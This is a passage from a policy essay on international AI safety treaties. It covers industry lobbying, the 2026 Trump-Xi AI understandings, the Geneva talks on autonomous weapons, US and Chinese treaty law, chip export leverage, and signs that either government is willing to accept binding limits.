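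The Council of Europe, which hosts the convention, needs a rule of this kind too. It has signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The agreement cannot have influenced the convention's text, which governments had finished long before, but it could influence how the conference of the parties later interprets words such as "other appropriate measures".

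Publishing the draft after each round would most directly address the complaint about secrecy. Campaigners and independent engineers could then spot a clause that blocks audits while negotiators can still change it. Diplomats object that they cannot make concessions in public, an argument the American delegation made in the Council of Europe talks. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the common text and every outside submission but keep each country's bargaining position confidential. Delegations would also have to register the meetings they hold with companies at home, where much of the lobbying probably takes place.

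Maggi and Ossa's model suggests that negotiators should invite lobbies that disagree with one another. They would hear only one view on release tests if they met frontier developers alone, so they could also invite businesses that buy models, insurers and independent auditors. The treaty could also state that its product rules are minimums and that no trade clause prevents a safety regulator from examining code, algorithms or weights. Companies could still try to narrow that exception, but they would have to do so in a published draft.

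To find out whether such safeguards work, researchers would again have to count failed requests as well as successful ones. Reviewers would compare each request with successive drafts without knowing whether it came from a company or a campaigner. If industry's success rate was much higher in the confidential parts of the talks than in the open ones, secrecy would be a likely cause. But governments may keep the most disputed subjects confidential, so researchers would need to compare clauses of similar importance. Companies might also stop writing down their requests once they knew researchers were counting them.

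Researchers could start studying industry's influence before any frontier safety treaty exists by looking at source-code clauses. Dozens of governments have negotiated these clauses, some with broad exceptions for regulators and some with narrow ones. Researchers could check whether countries that published their drafts got broader exceptions, and whether regulators bound by narrow exceptions later asked for less access to source code.

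## Would the United States and China make such a promise and keep it?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a safety treaty without both countries would miss many of the models governments most want to cover. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. They agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to an American official, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Neither is known to have promised to keep any safety rule for developers.

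### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

Trump's state visit to Beijing in May created new channels for consultation. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much these channels would achieve. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful, at least about the long term.

The talks became more specific on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion left out chip export controls. Within a week, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. Neither quoted passage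 defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA (2026), and officials mostly contacted each other directly. It could eventually give both governments a reason to keep rules that require developers to report incidents, because a government can warn another about an incident only if its own developers report it. But this reason is weak, because a government that repealed its reporting law would have less to pass on and could truthfully say that it had shared everything it knew.

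Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. No written statement from the talks includes this commitment. The Chinese state news agency's account mentions only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

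The understanding could mean very little or a great deal, because Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of their war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. A single approval could have covered all of them if only the operation needed approval, but if each strike did, somebody would have had to approve one about every 86 seconds.

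The looser version would be what Downs and colleagues call a shallow promise, since neither government wants a machine to start a war. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 November Trump also said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Earlier that week he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to limits that he and Xi set themselves. In that case he might accept an understanding with Xi but reject foreign inspectors, on whom the strongest proposals depend.

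In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the remarks it reports include no limit on what Chinese companies may build. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave a plausible reason for both governments' caution in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete.

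### One veto among 128 governments

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a conference in Geneva showed how hard it is to turn a principle like human control into law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, and its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

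*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. It began as a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still included negotiating prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia objected to that wording too, and by half past three it had been removed. Later that morning governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which might have no legal force.

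Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but was reluctant to accept a binding treaty on it. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. That is weak evidence that it would agree to be bound, because it could safely sound open while others were blocking the proposal.

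A consensus rule can protect a good treaty from later weakening, as it would in the MIRI draft, but it also lets the least willing government decide how strong the first version is. Majority voting would not have solved this problem in Geneva, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Governments that gave up on the convention wrote a ban on cluster munitions elsewhere in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Negotiators of a frontier safety treaty would face the same choice between weak terms that both main powers accept and strong terms that one of them ignores.

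### How the United States makes and leaves agreements

An American president can commit the country in several ways, but the ones that need the least support at home also give other countries the least assurance.

| Form | Approval needed | How a later government could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Political understanding | President | Stop observing it |
| Executive agreement | President | President gives notice |
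| Agreement approved by Congress | President and both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | President gives notice, possibly against Congress's wishes |
| Treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present | President gives notice, possibly against the Senate's wishes |

The Shenzhen understanding looks like the first kind. American law has long required officials to write down oral international agreements and report them to Congress, so a report would be a sign that the administration considers itself legally bound. A president can make a binding executive agreement alone, but only within his existing powers. He could probably promise to share information about incidents, but he could not create new testing duties for companies this way.

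A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the incoming Senate, so even if they all voted yes, 11 of the 44 Republicans would have to join them. This is possible, since 13 Republicans voted for the New START nuclear weapons treaty with Russia in 2010, when the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. But an AI treaty with China would need support from senators who distrust Beijing, and leaders of both parties in the House want tighter controls on chip sales to China. Companies that opposed the treaty could block it by persuading only 34 senators to vote no.

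A Senate that favors a treaty cannot start the process, because only the president can negotiate a treaty and submit it. He may also refuse to ratify it after the Senate agrees. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any treaty before then would need his support.

After the United States ratifies a treaty, Congress may still have to pass a statute before the treaty's duties apply to companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties are not enforceable as domestic law on their own and that the president cannot make them so by order. Congress can change a treaty's effect at this stage, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate consented to the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. That law allows the president to refuse an international inspection that he thinks might threaten national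 security, although the convention has no such exception. A similar exception for data centres would remove the best protection in the MIRI draft.

Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute that conflicts with it. American courts would then apply the statute, even though the United States would be breaking its promise to other countries.

US law does not settle whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without legislative approval. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed legislative approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political question for the president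 and Congress to settle. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought courts could decide such a dispute, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president.

Presidents have since acted as if they could leave treaties on their own. In May 2020 the Trump administration gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. A statute required it to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice, but it did not, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The department would probably say the same about the 2023 law on leaving NATO, or a similar law for an AI treaty. Such a law would at least put Congress on record against the president, which Powell found it had not done in 1979.

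The domestic statute may therefore outlast the treaty it implements. A president could end the treaty with a letter, but opponents of the statute would normally need both houses of Congress, including 60 senators, to repeal it. They might not need to repeal it, however, if the president stopped enforcing it.

### What would bind a Chinese government

Chinese law places few obstacles to making or dropping a treaty. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but it follows the Communist Party's direction. China has no court that could force the Party's leaders to keep a promise and no opposition party that could campaign against them for breaking it.

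Some features of China's political system could still favour lasting promises. Leaders who do not face competitive elections may give more weight to the future, and in Downs and colleagues' model, governments that do so can keep deeper agreements. Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, and China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. The party also has reason to prevent a loss of control over AI, because that could threaten its rule. Once it decides on a limit, it can probably make companies comply faster than an American regulator could.

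The same concentration of power lets the party relax a rule quickly. In April 2023 Chinese regulators published draft rules that would have made providers of generative AI guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and academics objected, the final version in July required them only to take effective measures to improve the data, and exempted systems not offered to the public. The regulators may have learned that the draft was unworkable, or they may have wanted to help the industry compete. Outsiders find it even harder to tell these reasons apart in China than in Europe, because China has no public register of lobbying meetings.

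A party that expects to stay in power also has little reason to restrain its successors, whereas Europe's new democracies had a strong motive to do so after the Second World War. The main restraints on Beijing would have to come from abroad, through inspections and the threat of losing something it wants.

Other governments might doubt a Chinese promise because voters cannot punish the leaders who break it. In a 2008 study, the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many authoritarian leaders face comparable pressure from powerful officials who can remove them. This pressure is weaker where one person controls appointments and the security services, as Xi Jinping largely does. Weeks studied threats in military crises, so her argument applies to treaties only by analogy.

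China's record is mixed. It has accepted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2015 Xi agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. Security researchers then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Britain says the security law China imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 violated their 1984 treaty on the territory, which China denies. Inspectors can check a chemical plant or a large data centre much more easily than they can monitor hacking or software research.

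Beijing has reasons to doubt American promises too. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. His assurance to Xi in Shenzhen doesn't cover the next president. He said that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

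### What a smaller group would sign

If the two governments will not make a binding agreement with each other, a group of countries could adopt common safety rules and withhold chips or market access from countries that refused them. The United States would be a useful member because American companies design most of the chips. Without it, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other large markets could still require the same tests of every model sold there, but they would risk American tariffs.

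Some allies have agreed to cooperate with the United States on AI security. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners agreed to the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, VOA reports. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. The declaration also aims to protect private investment and counter economic coercion.

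These terms protect the supply of AI technology rather than the public from unsafe models. Governments could sign them without asking their companies to accept a new test. But cooperation against smuggling would also help enforce a safety agreement, since inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. The group still has important gaps, as neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, has signed.

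China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. A group open to any country that accepted its safety rules would partly address that objection, but one meant to preserve an American lead would give China a reason to build its own supply chain instead.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, will agree on a broader AI "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. According to a Politico report relayed by Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an official familiar with the plan described something close to a coalition of the willing. The report adds that few people know what form the pact would take and that Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. If he insisted on consensus in the G20, he could face the same problem as the negotiators in Geneva.

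### Lobbying over the chips themselves

Chips work as a penalty only if a government is willing to halt sales after a breach and resume them once the other side complies. Companies have reasons to lobby against a cutoff. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026.

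That total included 150,000 for the Chinese company Tencent. If each was as powerful as an H100, together they could do as much computation as GPT-4's training run in less than a week, even at well below full speed. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But the approvals show that a company can persuade its government to give away leverage without negotiating a safety promise in return.

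Banning chip sales can waste leverage too. After a scandal at Nvidia in November, members of both parties pushed to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Unless Congress wrote an exception into the ban, the United States could not offer China the chips as a reward for accepting inspections. Supporters can reply that a ban slows Chinese developers immediately, whereas a threat to stop future sales works only if the president is willing to ignore the chipmakers.

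Companies disagree about selling chips to China. Nvidia gains from those sales, while Anthropic has supported export controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. Trump's cabinet is divided as well. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours sales, whereas Bessent takes a harder line towards China. Trump said in November that he wanted only older chips to go to China, and that China would make its own if it could not buy American ones.

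The leverage may shrink whatever Washington does. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind. China can also retaliate by restricting minerals that American manufacturers need. It threatened countermeasures after the Commerce Department moved on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A penalty that starts a trade war would cost the country imposing it a great deal, and that country's businesses would lobby to lift it.

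A law could reduce this problem by stating in advance what a country must do to buy chips and what would stop the sales. Officials would then have less discretion for chipmakers to lobby over. Such a law would be most useful if both countries had already agreed on the inspections that would trigger it, but their September talks did not cover chip controls.

### Steps that would show a change

Even without a treaty, several steps by either government would show that it was becoming more willing to accept limits. Steps that restrict more of what it can do later would be stronger evidence.

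| Step | Position by early December 2026 | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Run the incident channel under published rules | Agreed, but not working in mid-November | A fixed duty to share bad news |
| Publish the military understanding | Announced orally by one side | A text that others could use to allege a breach |
| Let both countries' experts test the same model | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods | Practice in judging each other's results |
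| Pass national laws with matching safety duties | Congress had passed no frontier law | Rules for an agreement to protect |
| Admit foreign inspectors to one large data centre | No such offer in the summit announcements | A check on non-enforcement |
| Tie chip sales to compliance | September talks excluded chip controls | A penalty for rollback |
| Bar the president from leaving the agreement alone | Such a law existed for NATO | Some protection from a change of president |

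The two governments could easily announce the first step and then abandon it, so a successful test of the channel would be better evidence than another statement about it. They could also begin exchanging testing methods soon. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the exchange would cover tests of advanced models before release. Sharing a method would not require either government to use it, but repeated tests of the same model would show whether their experts could agree on what counts as a failure.

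Under the White House accord, American companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China could judge how seriously Washington treats its own voluntary rules if the administration published the results. It would have less reason to trust a larger promise if companies missed the deadlines and faced no consequences.

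Trump and Xi had a fourth meeting planned for December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint written text with definitions and a date for the first inspection would go well beyond anything they had announced. The hardest test of the American promise would still come after January 2029, when a president who had not made it would have to decide whether to keep it.
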